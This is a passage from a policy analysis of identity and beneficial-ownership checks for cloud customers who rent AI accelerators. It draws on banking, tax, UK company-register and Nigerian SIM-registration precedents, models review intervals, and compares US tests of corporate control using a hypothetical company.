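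The privacy groups' comments were narrower than the industry's. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024) told the department that it generally supported the goal of stopping foreign hackers from exploiting American infrastructure but objected to making providers report subscriber information. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*, the duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models conflicts with the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars providers from giving customer information to the government without legal process. Both objections concern what providers send to the government. Lawmakers could require providers to check old customers and keep the results in their own files, without adding a reporting duty.

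Other commenters objected to the collection itself. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) opposed identity requirements across all infrastructure providers. CCIA argued that collecting data on every customer would clash with state privacy laws and with the European principle of collecting no more data than necessary. The problem in Europe is worse than CCIA suggested, because a company can rely on a legal obligation to justify processing personal data only if the obligation comes from European law or a European country's national law. An American regulation wouldn't count, so a provider would need another justification for collecting identity data from its existing European customers.

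Old customers have a privacy complaint that new ones don't. A new customer who dislikes an identity check can decide not to sign up, but an exiled journalist who has run a news site on the same server since 2017 would have to identify herself or move everything. CCIA said foreign governments might use similar rules to target journalists and dissidents. The best response is probably to leave such people alone. A news site doesn't need accelerators, so a rule that starts with accelerator users wouldn't reach her for years, if ever. For large business customers, the provider mostly needs company registrations and the names of parent companies, which are less sensitive than passports. The bureau also asked in 2024 whether providers should securely delete data on customers who turn out to be American, which would limit how much personal data a thief could steal.

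A customer with a three-year contract may object that it never agreed to name its owners, but this objection is weaker. Standard cloud terms usually let the provider change them with notice, and a regulation can require more of both parties than their contract does. Negotiated contracts could cause real problems, especially if the customer has promised its own investors confidentiality, but they are few compared with ordinary accounts, and lawyers can amend them one at a time. With a year's notice, many would come up for renewal before the duty applied.

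The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted programs based on good security practice in place of customer identification, and the Institute for Security and Technology saw potential in the same alternative in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024). One clear advantage is that a provider watching for abuse watches old and new accounts alike. In 2021 the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, described automated tools that compare an account's use with its past behavior. These presumably work better on accounts with more history, but even years of normal use don't reveal who owns the customer.

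### Banks mostly left old customers alone

In 2001 Congress told financial regulators to write identification rules, and it tied the duty to the opening of an account. The final rule for banks came out in May 2003, with a compliance date of October 1. It exempted existing customers who opened another account, provided that the bank had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. In later guidance, regulators said a bank could show this if it had run similar checks before the rule, sent the customer statements for years, or made loans that the customer repaid. For high-risk customers, a long relationship might not be enough.

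This is a sensible form of grandfathering because the exemption depends on what the bank knows about the customer, and the account's age is only evidence of that. A cloud rule could copy this condition, but many cloud providers would find it hard to meet. In 2003, American banks already held taxpayer numbers for most of their customers because tax law required it. A cloud provider may have only an email address and a card number. Five years of paid invoices would show that Harrow Creek is a real business, but not who owns 40% of it.

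From May 11, 2018, the Treasury's 2016 rule on beneficial owners required banks to identify the owners of a company each time it opened a new account, even if it had been a customer for decades. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) decided that requiring banks to review all existing accounts would be too burdensome. However, if a bank's normal monitoring turned up signs that an existing customer's ownership had changed, the bank had to update its records.

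Banks treat a certificate of deposit that rolls over, or a loan that renews, as a new account for some purposes. Read strictly, the rule would have required them to ask companies about their owners every time a six-month deposit renewed. FinCEN suspended the requirement for such products within days of the start date and permanently exempted many automatic renewals that September. Cloud providers would constantly face the same question of which events trigger the requirement, because customers start and stop servers every hour and many accounts never formally renew.

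Regulators don't seem to have published how many old accounts remained unchecked five or ten years after either bank rule, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence for both designs. A cloud rule could avoid this gap by making providers count their unverified accounts from the start.

### Britain and Nigeria gave everyone a date

Britain recently extended identity checks to existing company directors as well as new ones. Companies House, the national company register, had long accepted whatever people sent it. The directors it listed included a Jesus Christ and a Darth Vader, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). From November 18, 2025, new directors had to verify their identity before taking office. Existing directors had to do so when their company filed its next annual confirmation statement, which spread their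 deadlines over the following twelve months.

This combines a next-event design with a final date. It works because every British company has to file a confirmation statement every year, so nobody can avoid the event by doing nothing. Cloud accounts have no obvious equivalent. Annual contract renewal would work for large customers, and payment card expiry might work for small ones, though a card can take several years to expire.

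The results are fairly good, but late. Geary (2026) reported in *Millions of directors still unverified* that by the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control (the British term for those who own or control a company) had confirmed a verified identity. Some of the others weren't due yet. But Companies House, which has 5.5 million companies on its register, had sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance by May, according to Spotlight on Corruption. By November 11, a week before the transition ended, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements and 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement, according to *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026).

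If the same share of cloud customers, about 12%, failed to respond, the provider with 1,000,000 accounts would still have about 119,000 unverified ones after a year. British directors had stronger reasons to respond than most cloud customers would, since the check was free online and ignoring it was an offense. Companies House hopes to have every company either compliant or facing enforcement by the end of March 2027.

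The checks also disrupted ordinary business. Law Debenture's *Companies House and ECCTA* reported that the share of confirmation statements filed on time had dropped to 55%. Law Debenture sells help with such filings, so it has some interest in emphasizing the difficulty. But Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that 86% of customers surveyed by the register called the process straightforward. The two findings are compatible, since the check may be easy for people who attempt it while many others don't notice the request or leave it too late.

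So far the penalties have been mild. In September 2026 a London court fined three directors £80, £166 and £307, plus costs, in the first such prosecutions by the Insolvency Service, the government agency that investigates company misconduct. One of them verified her identity about nine months late, shortly before she appeared in court, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). Fines this small might prompt a forgetful director to verify, but they wouldn't deter a criminal.

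Through the checks, Companies House counted more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and 14,000 wrong addresses for people with significant control. The corrections equal roughly 0.6% of the more than 12 million verified appointments, and many of them must be old typing errors. The figures don't show how many frauds the checks uncovered, which is the number that would help most in deciding whether old accounts are worth checking.

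The British scheme also lacks some of the information required for cloud rules. As of June 2026, the government had given no timetable for extending it to companies that serve as directors of other companies, or to the officers of companies that control them. A customer's ultimate parent is hardest to find in these cases. A cloud provider can use the cleaner register to check its small British customers, but it will often have to trace a chain of corporate owners itself.

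In December 2020, Nigeria's telecoms regulator set a single deadline, giving mobile operators about two weeks to get a national identity number from every subscriber and block the SIM cards of those who didn't provide one. Only about 43 million people had such a number at the time, and the country had around 200 million active lines. Queues formed at enrollment centers during the pandemic, and the government repeatedly postponed the deadline, finally to March 31, 2022. That April, operators barred outgoing calls on more than 72 million lines, over a third of the total.

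Full disconnection followed in stages in 2024. After one round in late July, angry crowds gathered at operators' shops, and within days the regulator ordered the lines restored. In August it counted 153 million linked SIMs, or 96% of the total, up from about 70% in January. Part of that rise is probably due to dead or blocked lines dropping out of the count.

A single deadline with a hard penalty eventually reached nearly everyone, but this took more than three and a half years instead of two weeks, and tens of millions of people lost part of their phone service in the meantime. The main mistake was to demand a document that most customers didn't yet have. A cloud rule could repeat this mistake on a smaller scale by requiring, for example, certified ownership records from countries whose registers don't issue them.

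### Tax authorities started with the largest accounts

The best model for cloud accounts may be the rules that make banks look for foreign taxpayers. Under the US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), banks abroad have to identify their American customers. For individuals' accounts that were open on June 30, 2014, the standard agreement between the US and other governments set review deadlines by balance. Banks had one year for accounts above $1 million and two years for those between $50,000 and $1 million. They could skip accounts of $50,000 or less.

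Banks also had to review the largest accounts more thoroughly. For most accounts, a bank searched its electronic records for signs of a US connection, such as a birthplace, address or phone number, and contacted the customer only if it found one. For the largest accounts, it also had to ask the employee who managed the relationship and, where the electronic records were incomplete, search the paper files. Splitting money among several accounts didn't necessarily keep a customer below the thresholds, because banks had to add together the accounts their computers could link to one person. A small account that later grew past $1 million lost its exemption.

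FATCA exempted payments under many agreements already in force on July 1, 2014 from its withholding tax, unless the parties later made material changes to them. Banks still had to review the people behind existing accounts. A cloud rule could make the same compromise by leaving the price and length of an old contract unchanged while requiring the customer to name its parent company.

More than a decade after the cut-off date, some of the accounts left until last still have incomplete files. Many old customers never gave their bank a US taxpayer number, and the IRS has repeatedly agreed to tolerate missing numbers on pre-existing accounts, most recently for the years through 2027, as long as banks keep asking for them.

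The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014 for use between other governments, kept the same order but had no minimum balance for individuals. Banks in the first countries to adopt it had until the end of 2016 to review old individual accounts above $1 million and until the end of 2017 to review the rest. Governments could let banks skip old company accounts of $250,000 or less. By the OECD's count, governments exchanged information on 47 million accounts worth about €4.9 trillion in 2018, and on 84 million worth about €10 trillion in 2019. These totals include new accounts and grew partly because more countries joined, so they don't measure how complete the reviews of old accounts were. But they suggest that banks could review very large numbers of old accounts when they started with their own records.

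A similar cloud rule would use computing power instead of bank balances. The example provider might get 90 days to check its 300 largest customers, matching the grace period in the November 2026 export rule, and a year for the other 9,700 that rent accelerators. At the bureau's hourly rate, $200 buys about 1.7 hours of work per customer. The first group would therefore take around 510 hours, which two people could finish in under two months, and all 10,000 would take nine or ten people a year. The provider would add up the computing power of linked accounts before sorting customers, and would move a small customer to the front if it grew past the threshold.

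Chip counts are a poor guide to hacking, since a hacker can do plenty of damage from a cheap server, so a rule aimed at cyberattacks would eventually have to cover the remaining 990,000 ordinary accounts. There is little evidence that identity checks stop hackers, so it would be reasonable to see first what the checks on new accounts turn up, and to check each of these older customers at their next event or by a final date several years out. If the rule's only purpose is to control access to advanced chips, the provider could leave these customers alone until they ask to rent some.

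## How often should customer information be refreshed?

Checking every old account once would give a provider accurate records, but they would start going out of date immediately. Banks have the same problem, and most review each customer's file every few years. Regulators disagree about how much of that work is worth doing.

### How a bank refreshes a file

Suppose Harrow Creek Imaging opened an account with an Ohio bank in March 2023. The bank rated the company medium-risk based on its business, its owners, the countries it deals with and the payments it expected to make. This bank reviews high-risk customers every year, medium-risk customers every three years and low-risk customers every five, so Harrow Creek's next review is due in March 2026.

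A few weeks before that date, the bank's software opens a case. An analyst first checks what the bank can find without contacting the customer, such as the state company register, sanctions lists, news reports and three years of payments. The analyst then asks Harrow Creek for the rest, often by sending it the details on file to confirm or correct. This is quicker than filling in a blank form, but a busy employee can easily tick "no change" without reading the details.

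Next, the analyst compares the answers with the old file. If Harrow Creek has only moved offices, the bank can confirm the new address by phone and record it, according to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026). If instead one founder has sold her 40% to an investor abroad, the bank needs the investor's name, date of birth, address and identification number. The company has to certify this information, and the bank has to verify the investor's identity. The analyst also compares the account's payments with what the bank expected when it opened the account, since a jump in transfers abroad would need explaining even if the owners hadn't changed.

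The analyst then rates the customer's risk again and might move Harrow Creek from medium to high because of its foreign owner. That would bring the next review forward to March 2027. Finally, a second employee checks and approves the work. For high-risk customers, this is often a senior manager, who also decides whether the bank should keep the customer.

### What banking rules require

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Its Recommendation 10 requires banks to check that a customer's transactions fit what they know about the customer, and to keep that information up to date by reviewing existing records, particularly those of higher-risk customers. The FATF sets no interval for these reviews, and countries that follow its standard have made very different choices.

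The United States has no fixed schedule. In guidance first issued in August 2020 and reissued in May 2026, FinCEN wrote that there is "no categorical requirement" to update customer information periodically. A bank must update a file when its normal monitoring finds a change that affects the customer's risk, and it should then reconsider the customer's risk rating. A bank may still review files periodically, but a review doesn't by itself require it to ask about ownership. The Ohio bank could review Harrow Creek's file in 2026 without asking who owns the company and still comply, provided it had no particular reason for concern.

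Until February 2026, American banks had to check a company's ownership each time it opened a new account, which to some extent kept their information current. FinCEN then lifted that requirement. A bank may now limit these checks to a company's first account, to cases where it knows of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and to whatever its own risk procedures require.

On November 17, FinCEN proposed writing this relief into the rule, with comments due by January 19, 2027 (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026). WilmerHale, a law firm, welcomed the change because it saw little value in collecting the same information repeatedly. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, also supported the proposal. Its chairman said that banks would do better due diligence if they were freer to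 concentrate on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will require banks and other covered businesses to update customer information at intervals based on each customer's risk. Article 26, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, caps the interval at one year for higher-risk customers and five years for everyone else. Businesses must also review a customer's information whenever the customer's relevant circumstances change, even if no update is due. The rules take effect on July 10, 2027, according to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026).

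On September 30, the EU's new Authority for Anti-Money Laundering (AMLA) finished its draft standards on what information businesses must collect, but the European Commission has yet to adopt them, according to AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026). The version AMLA put out for consultation would give businesses the same one- and five-year limits to bring existing customers' files up to the new standard, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

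India allows much longer intervals. Banks there must update the records of high-risk customers every two years, medium-risk customers every eight and low-risk customers every ten, as Telangana Today (2026) reported. Customers are also supposed to tell the bank within 30 days when their documents change.

Banks struggled to keep even this slow schedule. Legality Simplified's *RBI directions for easing Updation/ Periodic Updation of KYC* reports that the Reserve Bank of India found a "large pendency", or backlog, of updates, including for accounts that receive government benefits. Customers also complained, and the Reserve Bank's *Updation/ Periodic Updation of KYC* (2025) advised banks to hold special camps, especially around rural branches. In June 2025 the Reserve Bank of India (2025) also told banks to let low-risk individuals keep using their accounts while their updates were late. These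 customers had until June 30, 2026, or a year after the original due date, whichever was later, to complete the update.

The backlog probably arose because a government program that began in August 2014 opened more than 100 million basic bank accounts within about six months. Many of them would have come due at almost the same time ten years later.

### From fixed cycles to continuous review

Many banks want to replace the full review they do every few years with smaller reviews whenever a customer's information changes. The industry often calls this "perpetual KYC". The bank's software monitors company registers, sanctions lists, news and the customer's own payments. When it finds a change, it tries to match the change to a customer and assess whether it is significant. A new phone number might go straight into the file, while a new majority shareholder would lead to a case for an analyst.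 The analyst then updates the affected part of the file and reconsiders the risk rating.

American guidance fits this approach. According to FinCEN, after a triggering event a bank has to update only the information that has changed. In principle, a bank that monitored its customers well could do without scheduled reviews.

European supervisors want both periodic and event-driven reviews. Sweden's Finansinspektionen says following up a customer means continually assessing whether the bank's information and risk rating are still right, and checking whether the customer's transactions match expectations. AMLA's draft guidelines from June 2026 combine periodic and event-driven reviews, according to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. Changes in identity, ownership or legal status would prompt a review, as would unusual transactions, bad press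 or a new line of business. AMLA expected to publish the final version in the last quarter of 2026.

The guidelines would reduce some routine work. Banks would not automatically have to collect a new passport when the old one expired, and could do a lighter periodic review of a low-risk customer with no new activity. An earlier draft of the EU standards, which appears in Springlex's *Article 23 Customer identification data updates in low-risk situations*, allowed lighter updates only if the customer's circumstances had not changed, no event had required an update, and the bank had found no suspicious activity. The five-year limit still applied.

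The draft guidelines would also allow an early review to reset the date of the next one, and the Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to AMLA consultation on Guidelines ongoing monitoring* (2026) supported this. If a bank reviews a customer in 2028 and again in 2030 because of a takeover, it could wait until 2035 for the next scheduled review. This makes sense if the 2030 review covered the whole file, but if the bank only corrected an address, everything else would go unchecked for seven years.

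CMS reports that under AMLA's draft, having advanced monitoring technology does not in itself prove that a bank's monitoring works. The EU's fixed refresh deadlines limit the damage bad software can do, because someone eventually has to look at the file. The American approach has no such deadline unless the bank sets one.

### How many files are out of date?

A simple formula shows what different review intervals achieve. It assumes that control of customers changes at a steady rate of r per year, that the provider reviews each file every T years, and that each review finds any change. It also assumes that the provider spreads its reviews evenly, so that the time since a file's last review is equally likely to be anything from zero to T years.

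If the provider last reviewed a file a years ago, the chance that control hasn't changed since is e^(−ra). The chance that the file is out of date is therefore 1 − e^(−ra). Averaging this over all ages from zero to T gives:

Share of outdated files = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

When rT is small, this is roughly rT/2, because the average file is T/2 years old and the chance of a change grows by about r each year.

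This example assumes r is 5%, which is not a measured rate. With a five-year interval, rT is 0.25 and 11.5% of files are out of date at any given time. With a one-year interval, 2.5% are. The table applies the formula to the longest intervals allowed in the EU and India.

| Interval | Longest allowed for | Outdated files at r = 5% | Reviews a year for 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | EU, higher-risk customers | 2.5% | 10,000 |
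| 2 years | India, high-risk customers | 4.8% | 5,000 |
| 5 years | EU, all other customers | 11.5% | 2,000 |
| 8 years | India, medium-risk customers | 17.6% | 1,250 |
| 10 years | India, low-risk customers | 21.3% | 1,000 |

The table applies these intervals to companies assumed to change hands at 5% a year. Its percentages are not estimates for Indian or European banks, because many of those banks' low-risk customers are individuals rather than companies.

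More frequent reviews soon bring little benefit for the extra work. Moving from a ten-year to a five-year interval requires 1,000 extra reviews a year and cuts the number of outdated files by about 980, or nearly one per extra review. Moving from two years to one requires 5,000 extra reviews a year and cuts the number by about 240, or one for every 21 extra reviews.

Suppose event triggers catch 80% of changes in control as soon as they happen, so that unnoticed changes occur at 1% a year instead of 5%. A five-year refresh cycle with these triggers then leaves about 2.5% of files out of date, the same as an annual cycle without them, because rT is 5% in both cases.

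It also takes much less work. With 10,000 accounts, the provider would do 2,000 scheduled reviews a year, and the triggers would prompt reviews for 400 of the roughly 500 changes in control. That makes 2,400 reviews instead of 10,000. At $200 per company check, the price used in the earlier million-account example, the cost falls from $2 million a year to $480,000.

This leaves out false alarms. The provider could investigate 7,600 false alarms a year, or 19 for every real change, before it did as many reviews as under the yearly schedule. Many should take less time than a full review. If an employee can dismiss one in 20 minutes, at the Bureau of Industry and Security's figure of $39, the provider could afford about 39,000 a year. Triggers based on ownership news would probably produce far fewer than that, but triggers based on computer use could produce false alarms much more often.

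### Where the arithmetic fails

The yearly schedule and the five-year schedule with triggers each leave about 250 of 10,000 files outdated at any given time, but the risks differ. With yearly reviews, all 500 changes a year go unnoticed for six months on average and never for more than a year. With triggers, only about 100 changes a year go unnoticed, but they stay that way for two and a half years on average and sometimes for nearly five. These longer gaps would be more useful to a foreign buyer who wanted quiet access to a large cluster.

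Such a buyer would have a good chance of managing it, because the fifth of changes that triggers miss is unlikely to be random. A listed company's takeover of a start-up will be in the news, but the sale of a holding company two levels up, in a country with a closed register, probably won't be. The 80% figure might therefore be reasonable for ordinary deals and far too high for concealed ones. There seems to be no good public data on either. If triggers caught only 40% of changes, a five-year cycle would leave 7.1% of files out of date. Delays would matter less. If triggers caught 80% of changes but took three months to do so, about 100 more files would be out of date, an increase of one percentage point.

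Scheduled reviews have a similar weakness, because a customer that hides a sale from the news can also lie on a form. FinCEN lets banks rely on what a company's representative tells them about its owners unless they know of facts that cast doubt on it. If each review caught an existing error only half the time, yearly reviews would leave about 7% of files out of date instead of 2.5%. The interval makes no difference for customers that always lie successfully. Checking answers against an independent source would often help more than asking the same question twice as often.

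The formula also assumes that every customer is equally likely to change hands, but a venture-backed start-up is surely more likely to do so than a university. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 customers change hands at a rate of 2% a year and the other 1,000 at 32%, which still averages 5%. If the provider reviews everyone every five years, 9.4% of files are out of date, and more than half of those belong to the 1,000 volatile customers. Reviewing the volatile group every year instead cuts the total to 5.8% and takes 2,800 reviews a year instead of 2,000. This is the best argument for risk ratings, but it works only if the rating reflects how likely a customer is to change hands, not just how much harm the customer could do.

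Finally, a new rule could easily break the assumption that reviews are evenly spread. If a provider verified all its old accounts at the end of 2028 and scheduled the next review for the end of 2033, the share of outdated files would climb to 22% just before the second review. Staff would also have few reviews to do for years and then 10,000 at once, much as may have happened at Indian banks. The provider can avoid this by spreading the second round over the five years, starting with the customers most likely to have changed.

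### What carries over to the cloud?

None of these banking rules applies to cloud providers, but much of the procedure would work for them. A provider can rate customers, send them their existing details to confirm, update only what has changed and have a second person approve the result. It can also skip much of what banks do, such as checking whether a founder's passport has expired. For Harrow Creek, the important questions are who owns it, whether it has a parent and where that parent is headquartered, whether it rents capacity to others, and what it uses the chips for.

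A bank has a large advantage over a cloud provider because it sees its customers' payments. When a company gets a new parent, its bank may see a loan arrive from abroad or dividends go to a new shareholder. Even a bank can miss a change, though. If a founder of Harrow Creek sells her own shares, the money goes to her and not through the company's account. A cloud provider sees even less of a customer's finances, usually only who pays the cloud bill. It mostly sees resource use, which is weak evidence of who controls the customer.

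Providers could still use a baseline of expected activity. FinCEN expects banks to judge later activity against what they learn at account opening, and wrote that a departure from the expected pattern may mean the bank needs to update customer information, including ownership. A cloud provider could record that Harrow Creek expects to run about 200 H100s to read medical scans, and compare a later request for 2,000 with that record.

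The biggest difference is speed, because a customer with approved limits and available chips can multiply its use of accelerators within days. If a training run lasts 90 days and starts at a random point in the review cycle, the chance that a scheduled review falls during the run is about 5% with a five-year interval and 25% with a yearly one. To guarantee a review during every such run, the provider would have to review each customer every 90 days, which means more than 40,000 reviews a year for 10,000 accounts. Even then, a review on day 89 would come too late to be much use. No realistic review schedule can control this risk, so a provider has to ask its questions when the customer requests the chips or starts using far more of them.

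A regular schedule is still useful for catching changes in control that nobody reported, and it should take into account how much computing power customers rent as well as the number of accounts. In the earlier example, 300 customers rented 1,000 accelerators each and 9,700 rented 20 each. If the provider reviews everyone every five years, customers with outdated files hold about 11.5% of the rented accelerators, assuming that large and small customers change hands equally often. Reviewing the 300 largest customers every year instead adds only 240 reviews a year and cuts that share to about 6%.

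Even a yearly review may be too slow for those 300. At a 5% rate, about 15 of them would change hands each year, and the provider would have the wrong owners on file for about seven at any time. Under the November 2026 export rule, one new Chinese parent could mean that the data center needs a license. Confirming ownership every quarter would cut the number with wrong owners on file to about two. This would take 1,200 checks a year and cost $240,000 at the full $200 each, or less if most checks were just a short confirmation from the customer and a search of the company register.

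Requests for more capacity are another good time to refresh a file, because the customer has a reason to reply. The American banking change suggests how to avoid asking too often. If 5% of companies change control each year, the chance that a company has done so between opening three accounts within a month is about 0.4%, so asking about its owners three times wastes effort. If it comes back after four years, the chance is 18%. FinCEN's relief treats both cases alike unless the bank's own procedures distinguish them. A cloud rule could instead require a fresh ownership check whenever a customer asks for substantially more accelerators and its last check is more than, say, six months old.

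## What counts as a change in who controls a customer?

A provider can ask about changes in control only if the rule defines control. US law has several tests for control, written for different purposes, and they can produce different results for the same company. Four of them matter most for cloud customers.

### The tests

Under the 2024 proposal, only individuals can be beneficial owners, and they must have either 25% of the customer or "substantial control" over it. The proposal doesn't seem to define "substantial control", but a 2022 FinCEN rule on company ownership reports defines it broadly, to include senior officers, anyone who can appoint or remove them, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions. If that definition applies, nearly every company has at least one beneficial owner, its chief executive, and each new chief executive is a new beneficial owner.

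The export test depends on whether the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates this test but defines neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent". A provider has to judge for itself whether headquarters means the registered office or the place where the executives work, and whether a shareholder with 45% can be a parent.

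BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists as a red flag, or warning sign of possible evasion, a customer whose ultimate parent's headquarters the seller can't locate. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to analyze ultimate beneficial ownership across their customer base to find such parents. This is sensible as long as the search covers parent companies as well as individuals.

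The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own at least 50% of it, directly or through other companies. Only their shares count, so a sale to any other foreign buyer does not make the company sanctioned.

The broadest test comes from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases of US businesses. Its regulations define control as the power, used or not, to decide important matters such as the budget, major contracts and the appointment of senior managers. That power can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal agreement to act together.

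The CFIUS regulations don't count some ordinary protections for minority investors as control, such as the right to block a sale of all the company's assets. A foreign lender doesn't gain control just by making a loan, but it may if the borrower is close to default and the lender could then take over. CFIUS has no authority over a foreign customer without a US business, though a cloud rule could apply its definition of control to customers anywhere.

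### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the 50% test to its own blacklists. The most important is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other parties that the government considers a national security or foreign policy risk. Until then, a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company escaped the restrictions unless the department listed it too. The department worried that listed companies were setting up new firms to get around the restrictions. Its Affiliates Rule automatically applied them to any foreign company in which listed parties held a combined stake of at least 50%.

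The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives an example. Companies A and B are both on the Entity List, and they own 35% and 15% of Company C. Together they own 50%, so C is restricted. C owns half of Company D, so D is restricted too. The rule does not multiply shares along the chain, which would give A and B a combined stake of only 25% in D. If A and B together owned 49% of C, and C owned all of D, their combined stake in D would be 49%, but neither C nor D would be restricted.

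The rule made exporters responsible for working out who owned the other companies in a deal. If an exporter knew that a listed company held shares in a customer but didn't know how many, it had to find out, get a license or identify an exception before shipping.

The rule was in force for six weeks. A second notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it from November 10, 2025, and scheduled its return for November 10, 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce between the US and China.

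As of early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is suspended, and it will take effect again in January unless the bureau extends the suspension again. A provider that already asks customers about their owners may want to record what percentage each owner holds, since it could need those figures within weeks.

### Three changes at Harrow Creek

Harrow Creek has 1,000,000 shares. Its two founders start with 400,000 each, and employees and early backers hold the rest. Each of the following events is a separate scenario.

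In the first case, an investment fund has already bought out the employees and early backers, which gives it 20%. Harrow Creek then issues 250,000 new shares to raise money. The fund buys 150,000 of them and small investors buy the rest. The fund now has 350,000 of 1,250,000 shares, or 28%. Each founder's share has fallen from 40% to 32%, but nobody has taken over the company.

Whether this adds a beneficial owner depends on who owns or controls the fund. If one woman owns all of it, she indirectly owns 28% of Harrow Creek, which is above the 25% threshold. If she owns 60% of the fund, her indirect stake is only 16.8% (60% of 28%). But if her 60% lets her decide how the fund votes, she arguably controls the whole 28%, and the proposed definition covered anyone who "owns or controls" enough shares. A fund manager who has no money in the fund but controls its votes could also qualify.

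Under the other tests, control probably hasn't changed. The founders together still hold 64% of the votes, so the fund is not a parent company. The fund's stake would count toward the 50% test only if the fund were a restricted party, and other restricted parties would then need to own another 22% to meet the test. If the fund is foreign, CFIUS would probably not consider it in control, but a board seat could still bring the deal under review if Harrow Creek held health data on more than a million people.

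An investor can also reach 25% without buying anything. If Harrow Creek had bought back and canceled 200,000 of the founders' shares instead of issuing new ones, the fund's original 200,000 would have become 25% of the remaining 800,000. A customer could easily fail to report that change because it has no new investor.

In the second event, a publicly traded company in Shenzhen buys 450,000 shares, including one founder's entire holding of 400,000. It now owns 45% of Harrow Creek. The contract also lets it veto the annual budget and the choice of chief executive.

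The 25% test works badly here. The buyer is a company, so it can't be a beneficial owner. An individual would have to own about 56% of the Shenzhen company to hold 25% of Harrow Creek through it, and in this example nobody owns nearly that much. The provider would remove the founder who sold and might have no one to add. Its records would then list one American beneficial owner instead of two, even though a Chinese company had just gained a veto over Harrow Creek's budget. The "substantial control" test might still cover an executive in Shenzhen who personally decides how to use the veto.

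It is also unclear whether the Shenzhen company is now Harrow Creek's ultimate parent. International accounting standards offer some guidance. They require a company to include another in its accounts if it has power over the other in practice, even without a majority stake. In one of their examples, a 48% stake is enough because thousands of small shareholders own the rest. In another, 45% is too little because two other investors have 26% each. At Harrow Creek, the remaining founder has 40% and could outvote the Shenzhen company with the support of most of the small shareholders. The Shenzhen company's veto lets it block a budget but not set one. It is therefore probably not the parent, though a provider whose license depended on the answer should ask the bureau.

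The 50% test isn't met either, even if the buyer is on a sanctions list, unless other sanctioned parties own at least another 5%. The bureau took the same approach to the Affiliates Rule. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, the rule didn't apply to a company if listed parties controlled it but owned less than half of it, though a large minority stake or shared directors called for more investigation. Under the CFIUS definition, by contrast, the Shenzhen company almost certainly has control, because its veto gives it a say over the budget and the chief executive, which are both important matters.

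For the third event, suppose instead that Harrow Creek belongs entirely to Maumee Health, an invented, publicly traded Ohio company with no large shareholders. A publicly traded company in Shanghai buys all of Maumee. Maumee is still Harrow Creek's only shareholder, and Harrow Creek's name, address and account administrators stay the same.

If the Shanghai company has no large shareholders either, no individual owned 25% of Harrow Creek before the sale and none does afterward. But its ultimate parent is now in Shanghai instead of Ohio, which meets the export test, and a foreign company can now make all the decisions that matter to CFIUS. A sale to a Toronto buyer would still be a change in control for CFIUS, but it would not meet the export test.

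| Event | Individual with 25% or substantial control | Ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | 50% owned by restricted parties | Foreign power over important matters (CFIUS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund goes from 20% to 28% | Yes, if one person owns the fund or controls its votes | No | No, unless the fund is restricted and similar owners hold another 22% | Probably not, even if the fund is foreign |
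| Shenzhen company buys 45% and gains a veto | Not through ownership; possibly through substantial control | Probably not, but "parent" is undefined | No, unless the buyer is restricted and similar owners hold another 5% | Yes |
| Shanghai company buys the Ohio parent | Not through ownership | Yes | Only if the buyer is under sanctions | Yes |

(The Affiliates Rule wouldn't reach Harrow Creek in the last case even if it were in force, because it applies only to foreign companies. The sanctions test has no such limit.)

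None of the tests detects all three events. A provider that asked only about individuals with a 25% stake would probably notice the fund, which matters least, but miss both Chinese purchases.

The fund's new stake calls for an updated record. The provider should find out who controls the fund and verify that person, but it has no reason to re-verify the founders or ask what the chips are for. The other two events justify full re-verification, in which the provider checks the owners, parent, authorized users and intended use as if the customer were new. In both cases, someone the provider has never checked can now influence what the company does with its servers.

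### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold mostly catches ordinary fundraising. Suppose two founders each own half of a company. Four investors then buy in, one per funding round, and hold 15%, 20%, 15% and 10% right after their respective rounds. By the end, the investors own about 9%, 15%, 14% and 10%, and each founder owns 26%. The company would have reported a new owner after every round under a 10% threshold, but none under a 25% threshold.

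If 1,000 of a provider's customers were start-ups that raised money every two years, a 10% threshold would produce about 500 reports a year. At $200 per company check, that would cost $100,000 a year. The provider could afford this, but most of the money would go towards checking investors who have no say in what the company runs.

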